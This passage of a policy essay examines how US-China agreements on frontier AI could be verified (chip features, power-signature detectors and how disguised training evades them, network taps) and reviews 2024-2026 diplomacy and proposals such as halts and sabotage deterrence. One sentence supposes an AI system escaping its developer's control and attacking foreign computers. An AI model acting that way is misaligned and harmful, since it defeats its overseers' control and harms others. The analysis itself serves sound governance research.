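As with the denatured fuel of 1946, inspectors would have to make sure nobody undid the restriction. Slow links would also interfere with permitted work on images and video, and would be less effective if training came to consist mostly of inference.

A developer would keep complete records of a training run, including copies of the unfinished model, so that a verifier could re-run samples of it. The verifier would choose parts of the run at random and repeat them in a data centre that both governments trusted. The data centre would output only whether the results matched. Such a data centre would be difficult to build because each government would suspect that the other had tampered with the chips.

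Scher and Thiergart also consider agreements that require safety tests. A verifier would need to know that the tested model was the one in use. Secure areas inside chips could help prove this, but existing chips may not withstand an attack by a capable state. Researchers also still have trouble finding out everything a model can do.

Many of these difficulties disappear if inspectors are allowed to read the code. Scher and Thiergart therefore think that governments could verify many agreements soon if they accepted enough intrusion. Their view is technically reasonable, but it requires the kind of access that the Soviet Union refused in 1946.

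### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and divided verification into checking that declared work is honestly described and permitted, and checking that there is no undeclared work. They propose six largely independent layers for doing both: security features in chips, network taps, sensors that measure quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence.

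Security features in the chips would give the most detailed view of what the chips were doing, but governments would find them hardest to trust, because one side may have designed or made the chips and engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors avoid this expense because technicians could fit many of them to existing machines, although the most thorough taps would require new networking hardware. Inspectors would have to infer what the chips were doing from outside measurements, and could be wrong.

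The three layers that rely mainly on people need the least preparation. Developers listed 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and any of them might notice a violation. A government that wanted to cheat could use a small team and watch it closely. Automation will also reduce the number of possible witnesses. The same trend complicates limits on research itself, which are the subject of *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). Such limits are easier to check while few people can do the work and they need large computers to test their ideas.

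Several imperfect layers of verification can be strong together. If three layers each missed half of all violations, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss only one violation in eight. But one government would control the buildings, write the secrecy laws and employ or supervise many of the staff, so the failures might well be related. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose the task where detection is least likely. Excellent monitoring of known data centres would therefore do little good if a government could hide enough chips elsewhere.

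### Laboratory tests and paper designs in 2026

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested power signatures on a single Nvidia H200 chip. He clamped a sensor to the chip's power supply, recorded permitted work, and had a program flag anything that looked different. The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in any of five ways. It also detected all 188 test episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

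The model was small, and no test included an operator who adjusted the disguise to defeat the detector. The method can also fail if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is making the first recording of permitted work, because the program can learn to classify training as normal and raise no alarm.

False alarms would be a problem on a larger scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than a thousand an hour. Investigators could ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising them together, but they would have to try this in a large data centre to learn how well it works.

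Kimpson also describes two other tests from 2026, one by Gargiulo and Kulp and one by Rahman and Tajdari, of programs that learned from examples of both training and other work. The programs were right 97 and 98 per cent of the time in ordinary conditions. Against some unfamiliar disguises, detection fell to 43 per cent in one study and to between 48 and 88 per cent in the other, though Gargiulo and Kulp restored it to at least 98 per cent with an additional test.

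Network taps are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would sit between a data centre and the outside world. It would calculate short digital fingerprints of all the data passing through and send only those to the verifier. The verifier could later pick some at random and ask the operator to produce the matching data inside a secure facility. If one record in a thousand were false, checking 3,200 records would give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

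The device would make it hard to send the results of a secret computation out through the monitored cables, though it would not stop the computation itself. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. In his own working draft, Cankaya combines such taps with sealed sites for checking the data, and wants a system that governments could install within weeks or months. He asks other experts to find faults in the design before anyone tests it in a laboratory.

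Cankaya also notes that a fingerprint that fails to match could mean cheating, a software error or a stray cosmic ray, a problem that better detectors would not remove. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, but a cheat can exploit a verifier that readily accepts excuses. He wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations.

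Baker and colleagues mention a pilot project in which the UK AI Security Institute used secure chip features to run confidential safety tests with the developer Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined. This is the closest thing to a field trial, but the participants were cooperating, so it did not test whether the method would work against a hostile government.

### How much certainty is enough

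In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on underground nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative*, an article for War on the Rocks, that no instrument had produced either number.

Daley expects the same argument over AI and thinks the technology will make it worse. A government that fears espionage will restrict what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the government's fear. Better analysis does not necessarily help, because a program that finds a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from the same data. A government must even consider what future programs might learn from records it hands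 over today.

Daley's remedy is to design monitoring so that the inspected side can check exactly what information leaves the building. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a state. He also assumes that each government values early warning of what the other is doing. A leading state that expected a small lead to become a permanent advantage would have little reason to give its rival that warning, however good the sensors were.

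Daley is somewhat more hopeful about verifying training than the political scientists who expect AI to fall into a "dead zone" for arms control, because a large training run needs a conspicuous building full of unusual equipment. These features make the building easier to find, but they don't help identify what kind of work is done inside.

### How AI compares with fission

Chips are in some ways easier to count than uranium, because each chip is a separate object that can carry a serial number, while inspectors have to weigh and sample uranium as it changes between ore, gas and metal. But the amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes slowly, whereas the number of chips needed for a given model keeps falling. Inspectors can also infer less about an owner's intentions from a chip count. Uranium for power stations usually needs further enrichment before it can go into a bomb, but the same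 chips can train a permitted model one week and a forbidden one the next.

In 1946 the American government controlled all the main atomic plants. Today private companies own most AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, though many of them are used for work other than AI. The companies have secrets to protect from competitors as well as foreign governments, and a state would need domestic laws to make them admit inspectors.

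Ownership is much more concentrated among suppliers. Three companies make the fast memory that the chips need, and a single company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. The supply of uranium ore also looked concentrated in 1946, but it did not stay that way. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the present concentration of chip manufacturing may not last either.

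The greatest difference is that an AI model can be copied. Every bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, so a state that seizes one bomb's worth can make one bomb. A finished model is a file, and anyone who obtains it can run as many copies as their chips allow. Copying leaves the original in place, so its owner may not notice the theft. The 1946 plan relied on the warning time after a state seized a plant. With AI, most of the warning time comes before training ends. Daley points out that discovering a forbidden training run after someone has copied the model is informative but comes too late to serve as a warning.

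Monitors would therefore need to work continuously during training, and developers would have to keep the weights from leaving the data centre afterwards. Scher and Thiergart think keeping the weights there may be the only way to monitor how people use a model. They add that protecting weights against the most capable states could take many years.

### Building the tools before the agreement

Ansari rated twenty hardware mechanisms and found that the ones most useful for a treaty were the least developed. He cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. A government that wanted them in most chips by 2032 would therefore have to start now, and might still miss that date.

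Ansari would accept a lower standard than perfect security. The IAEA tries to ensure that inspectors notice tampering rather than to make it impossible, and he thinks the same principle could apply to AI hardware. This would make the engineering easier, though inspectors would still have to visit the machines.

An agreement might end before better tools are ready. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled two countries that pause the development of frontier AI. As computing power grows during the pause, a country that secretly resumes work can reach the frozen frontier sooner, so the other has less time to respond. Cheaper monitoring makes the pause last longer, but even at half the assumed cost it lasts only about 32 months. That estimate depends on Gan's assumptions, but 32 months is much less than the five and a half to eight years that the built-in meters might take.

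Scher and Thiergart list the work that needs to start early: guard processors, a data centre that both sides trust, tracking of chips and their supply chain, chips that can only do inference, and better protection for model weights. Much of this would be useful for domestic regulation even if no treaty followed. Baker and colleagues knew of $4.1 million in grants for guard processors in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025. Both sums are small next to the $120 billion that replacing insecure chips could cost.

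If governments reached an agreement before these tools were ready, they would have to rely on inspectors, cameras, chip registers and staff, or shut down some of the chips. A leading state could prepare some of the better tools alone, but its rival would have little reason to trust equipment it had not helped to design or test. Daley recommends joint testing before either side commits to a position. Scientists from many countries spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a pace he thinks is far too slow for AI. He suggests short rounds of tests, starting, if necessary, with unofficial groups or with each country working separately.

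## Proposals and talks on AI between the United States and China

The United States and China have not yet agreed to any limit on AI that would require inspectors, chip registers or network taps to verify. By early December 2026 they had agreed to talk, to warn each other of incidents and, according to the United States, to keep humans involved in military decisions. Researchers and company leaders have proposed much stronger measures, from a joint halt to air strikes on data centres.

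### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology. That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Probably neither government had wanted to let a machine make that decision, so the promise required little of them, and they provided no way to check it.

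President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, soybeans, beef and poultry but does not mention AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry announced on 19 May that the two countries had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to a headline carried by the Chinese business news site 每经网 in *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通* (2026).

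Outside experts differed in how they read the summit. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, noted in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that the new Board of Trade would deal only with "non-sensitive goods". That appeared to leave AI, advanced chips and export controls out of the bargaining. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai said that the meeting had helped to bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks, and that the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising.

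Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC that talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead". Stimson had argued much the same in a private memorandum in 1945, when he wanted to approach Moscow while the American advantage lasted. Because Bessent said it on television, Chinese officials could conclude that China would get better terms once it had caught up.

### The September agreement

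Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. In *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese State Council published almost the same text, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints both versions.

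The two versions use different names for the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead. The Chinese version still uses "AI". When a reporter asked about this, the Foreign Ministry said that China respected the American wording, but not that China would use it (刘, 2026, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*). The disagreement is trivial, but the two governments could just as easily publish different accounts of a limit on training.

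Neither government has explained what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that before the summit the Americans had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war.

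Such a channel is useful when both governments want the facts known, for example if an AI system escapes its developer's control and starts attacking computers abroad. It would not help either government find something the other wanted to hide. Still, analysts told CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), that the summit's working groups could keep disputes from escalating, even though the summit had produced no major breakthrough.

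The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House and that Trump resisted curbs. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote afterwards that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

On 28 September, a Chinese spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, was asked whether talks between the two countries were a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo answered that China wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel and would also keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

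China had been building up this position since at least July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Chinese officials see the American chip controls as an attempt to bring that about. In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi described the new overall relationship with the United States as one in which neither side sought "unilateral absolute advantage". On AI specifically, he said that the two countries should draw on their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other.

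This is a polite form of the Soviet objection of 1946, that a country proposing a plan from a position of strength may be trying to preserve its advantage. Like the Soviet Union then, China has an interest in raising this objection whether or not it would accept inspectors, and it has not said publicly that it would.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent set out the American agenda on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two governments to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said they should have no illusions about their differences.

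This resembles the offer to exchange basic science more than any other offer made between 1944 and 1946. The disadvantage to the leading state is also similar, though probably smaller. A government that explains how it tests a model for dangerous abilities helps its rival make safer models, but it also reveals which abilities it looks for and which it might miss.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC what they had agreed about military AI, which he called by the American abbreviation SI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the full sentence in which he gave two versions of the agreement. The first was that humans would always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and the second was that AI would not be autonomous "for major military actions". A drone that picks its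 own target during a battle would break the first rule but perhaps not the second, and armies are much more interested in such drones than in letting software start a war.

The Chinese account is even vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the report by Xinhua, the state news agency, in which Xi says the two countries should guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The report does not mention military decisions or any agreement about them. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Neither Bessent's interview nor the Xinhua report describes an exchange of testing methods.

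A rule that a human must approve an attack is among the hardest to check. A software setting can determine whether a drone waits for an order or acts without one, and its owner can change that setting after the inspectors have left. The United States and China have not tried to solve this problem, and none of the commitments on AI they have published since 2024 includes verification.

They have also kept the bargaining over chips separate from the talks on safety. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China may buy under licence. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build up its own industry. He also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used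 in cyberattacks. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How long the American lead is

Bessent's argument depends on a lead that nobody outside the companies can measure well. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared benchmark scores of the best public models. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model whose weights anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models, which are American. The research group Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a gap about twice as long on cybersecurity.

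Both figures compare models that people can use, so the gap between the laboratories could be wider. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that his company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. If other American developers did the same, China would seem to catch up even if it made no progress. Chinese companies may also have better models than they release, though they have had less reason to hold them back.

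Benchmarks can also overstate a follower's position. A developer can get close to the leader cheaply by training a model on a stronger model's answers, but this is a poor way to overtake it. Scores also measure how good one copy of a model is, not how many copies a country can run. That number depends on chips, where Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind".

Chips and methods can partly replace each other. Scher and Thiergart estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. If China's methods were three months behind American ones and everything else were equal, China would need about 1.3 times as much computing power to match the Americans. At six to seven months behind, it would need 1.7 to 1.9 times as much. A country with plenty of chips could make up the difference, which is why the United States restricts China's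 access to them.

Either estimate is short compared with the four years between the first American and Soviet atomic tests. The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission took six months to produce a report that the Soviet Union did not support, and engineers expect some of the better tools for monitoring AI to take several years. If a three-month lead ended when China reached today's American level, it would run out before such a negotiation finished.

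The American lead in AI need not end when China matches present American models, because American developers will have moved on by then. A lead of three months could last for years, whereas the atomic monopoly ended with the first Soviet test. Whether the lead would be worth anything in a negotiation depends on how people expect the race to end. If AI improves gradually, being three months behind is a minor disadvantage. If the first country to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, could quickly disarm the other, three months could be decisive. In Bas and Coe's terms, the two cases differ in how far one success would shift the balance of power.

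### Bargaining from the lead

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed a way for democracies to use a lead in AI. A coalition of them would secure its supply of chips, deny chips to its adversaries and use powerful AI to gain military superiority. It would offer other countries the benefits of AI in return for their support. As more countries joined, the adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and accepting the same benefits. He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

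Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was more explicit about timing. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he proposed that the United States wait until it was clearly going to win the AI race and then offer China a deal. China would accept limits on the spread of the technology, and in return the United States would share its peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's internal affairs. Aschenbrenner reasoned that China would negotiate once it knew it could not win, and that a decent offer might keep it from attacking American data centres in desperation.

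Under both plans, the rival gives up its programme after the leader's advantage has become overwhelming. The threat is strongest then, but the leader's promises are also least reliable, because a China without advanced AI could do little if a later president decided to interfere. China therefore has good reason to act before the lead becomes decisive, by stealing model weights, by sabotage or by threatening Taiwan, where factories make most of the advanced chips. Fearon's declining state attacks for the same reason. Aschenbrenner saw the danger of a last-minute attack, but he proposes to prevent it with a promise that nothing would enforce.

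By 2026 Amodei was also arguing for slowing down. In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. Six weeks is half of the lead that Raschka measured, but *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Other American companies continue their work during the delay, and Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research. A company that slows down alone therefore reduces its country's lead only slightly and gives the country little extra time.

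Another way to use the lead would be to sell China better chips in return for commitments on safety. Writers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, have argued against such a trade. The buyer could go back on the deal more easily than the seller. A chip works for years after delivery, and the seller has no practical way to recover it. The buyer can drop a promise to test its models, or keep it only on paper, and the seller may never find out. Stimson's 1945 offer had a similar weakness, since the Americans would have stopped making bombs in return for a Soviet promise that they could not check.

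The objection is weaker if the deal includes verification. The United States could release chips in small batches, sending each batch only after inspectors had access to the last, and build tracking into the hardware before delivery. But China would then be running its AI industry on chips that its rival had designed to monitor it. That may be one reason China is already ordering so few American chips.

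### Stopping before superintelligence exists

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, proposes that the United States and China stop before either builds superintelligence. A coalition led by the two countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor all but the smallest groups of AI chips, and prohibit research that would make superintelligence easier to build or the agreement harder to verify. People could still use existing models.

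The reasoning differs from that of every atomic proposal. An atomic bomb threatened the rival of the country that built it but was unlikely to harm the builder. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence would probably harm everyone, including its builder, because they expect that nobody could control it with present methods. If both governments believed this, neither would gain much by cheating, and the commitment problem would largely disappear. If only one believed it, the other would still see an advantage in building superintelligence first.

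Some influential Chinese scientists share the concern. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, who won computer science's highest award, and other Chinese researchers met Western colleagues in Beijing and agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. At a meeting in Venice that September, Chinese and Western scientists called for independent research into verification, so that countries could check each other's claims about safety. The scientists were speaking for themselves, but the Chinese authorities' AI safety framework of September 2025 also lists loss of human control among the risks, and Xi has raised human control with Trump at two summits.

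A halt would suit China better than the Baruch Plan suited the Soviet Union. The United States would keep its better models, much as the Baruch Plan would have let it keep its bombs during the transition, but China would keep models that are nearly as good. Bohr had wanted a similar approach, made before the bomb existed, when there was no monopoly to protect. A halt would still freeze the American advantage in chips, unless the agreement also shared out the computing power it allowed.

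The main technical weakness is the low limit of 10²⁴ operations, which about a thousand H100 chips could pass in a month. A building for that many chips would be much smaller than those investigators can reliably find by satellite. Scher and colleagues think their terms would work if governments adopted them today, but they admit that the political will does not exist. Trump's reluctance in September to add new guardrails supports their assessment, since he wanted to preserve American leadership.

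### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and the AI executive Alexandr Wang rely on deterrence rather than an agreement. They argue that if a state were building AI that could disarm a rival great power, the rival would sabotage the project first. Since each side can expect this, each should hesitate to make an open bid for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would retaliate.

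The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state might start by spying on the project and then secretly corrupt a training run. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on the order of these steps so that nobody mistakes an attack on a data centre for the start of a general war. They also want large data centres built far from cities. They oppose an American crash programme like the Manhattan Project, because China would notice it and respond.

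In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A government can see missile launches, but it might not recognise the training run that leads to superintelligence, and its rival might not either. It also cannot be sure how much a successful attack would achieve, since the developer may have copies of the model elsewhere. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has always had to work with unclear red lines and incomplete intelligence.

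A threat can deter without being certain, but uncertainty about what the rival is doing also leads to mistaken attacks. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the worried state strikes a programme that may not exist. The Americans misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb by four years, although they knew what building a bomb required. Nobody knows what superintelligence requires, so a government could misjudge a rival's progress by at least as much in either direction.

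### Whether the threats would be believed

No government has issued an ultimatum over AI. The proposal closest to Russell's is *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), an article in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Scher works. It called for an international agreement to halt large training runs. Like Russell, Yudkowsky wanted an agreement rather than a war, but he wrote that countries in the agreement should be willing to destroy a data centre outside it by air strike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

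Russell's ultimatum would have needed the means and the will to carry it out, a way to tell whether the target had complied, and a believable promise to leave the target alone if it complied. The AI threats differ in which of these conditions they fail to meet.

| Threat | Means | Will | Telling whether the target complied | Safety after complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of a bid for superintelligence | Both countries have them, but the delay gained is uncertain | Doubtful until the danger looks close | Poor, because nobody can define the forbidden step | Poor; the other country may carry on |
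| Air strikes on data centres outside a halt | Ample against small states; against China or the United States they would mean war | Depends on leaders believing that superintelligence could kill everyone | Better, with a fixed limit and inspectors | Better, because the halt also binds the states that enforce it |
| Withholding American chips | In use already, but China is buying few | Well established | Impossible without inspectors | Poor; Washington has changed its rules repeatedly |

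Chip controls are the only one of the three that the United States has carried out. They are not yet a threat in the strict sense, because the United States has not said what China could do to have them lifted. An offer to lift them would be hard to trust, because the United States has changed its policy repeatedly. In April 2025 it stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and that summer it allowed them again. In December Trump agreed to sales of the stronger H200 to China, and less than a year later his administration tightened the rules on remote access.

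The strikes that Yudkowsky proposed best meet the last condition, since a country that gave up its data centres would see every other country do the same. Russell's and Baruch's schemes would both have left the United States armed for some time after the Soviet Union had complied. But a threat against China would also require the will, which the cases of 1948 and 1964 suggest presidents seldom have when the target is large and the danger is still distant. China also has nuclear weapons that can reach the United States, which neither the Soviet Union in 1948 nor China in 1964 had. Unlike any of the atomic threats, sabotage is something China could carry out too, so the leading state has as much to fear from it as the rival does.

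### The Baruch Plan as a model for AI

Writers on AI have been citing the Baruch Plan for more than a decade. Nick Bostrom discussed it in *Superintelligence* (2014), along with Russell's and von Neumann's views on war, as an example of what a state might do with a temporary monopoly. The Italian campaigner Rufo Guerreschi founded the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which wants the United States and China to lead in creating a strong international authority. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their history with AI in mind and used the plan mainly as a lesson in how such efforts fail.

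Guerreschi's group is right that in 1946 a leading state publicly offered to put its most powerful technology under an international body, a step governments usually regard as unthinkable. But "Baruch Plan" is an odd name for an appeal to a rival, because the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to make the American advantage permanent. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report would be a better model because it proposed international ownership without Baruch's quarrel over the veto.

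The comparison is misleading in other ways. The United States had the only atomic bombs in 1946, while China has AI models only months behind the best American ones and already uses them throughout its economy. Both countries would have to give up something they already have. This makes the sacrifices more equal, which Zaidi and Dafoe thought might have helped in 1946, but it also leaves the United States without a monopoly to trade away. Aschenbrenner's proposal fits the precedent best because it assumes a decisive American victory, which has not happened.

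The United States and its rival have also swapped positions on international control. In 1946 the United States proposed a world authority through the United Nations, where it could count on ten votes out of twelve. The Soviet Union objected that the majority would use the authority against it. Now China wants to work through the United Nations, where many developing countries share its complaint about being shut out of the technology, and the United States objects to "global governance". Each country seems to have preferred the forum where it expected more support. China's enthusiasm for the United Nations is therefore poor evidence that it would let international inspectors into its data centres. The United States could learn more by asking China to admit them.
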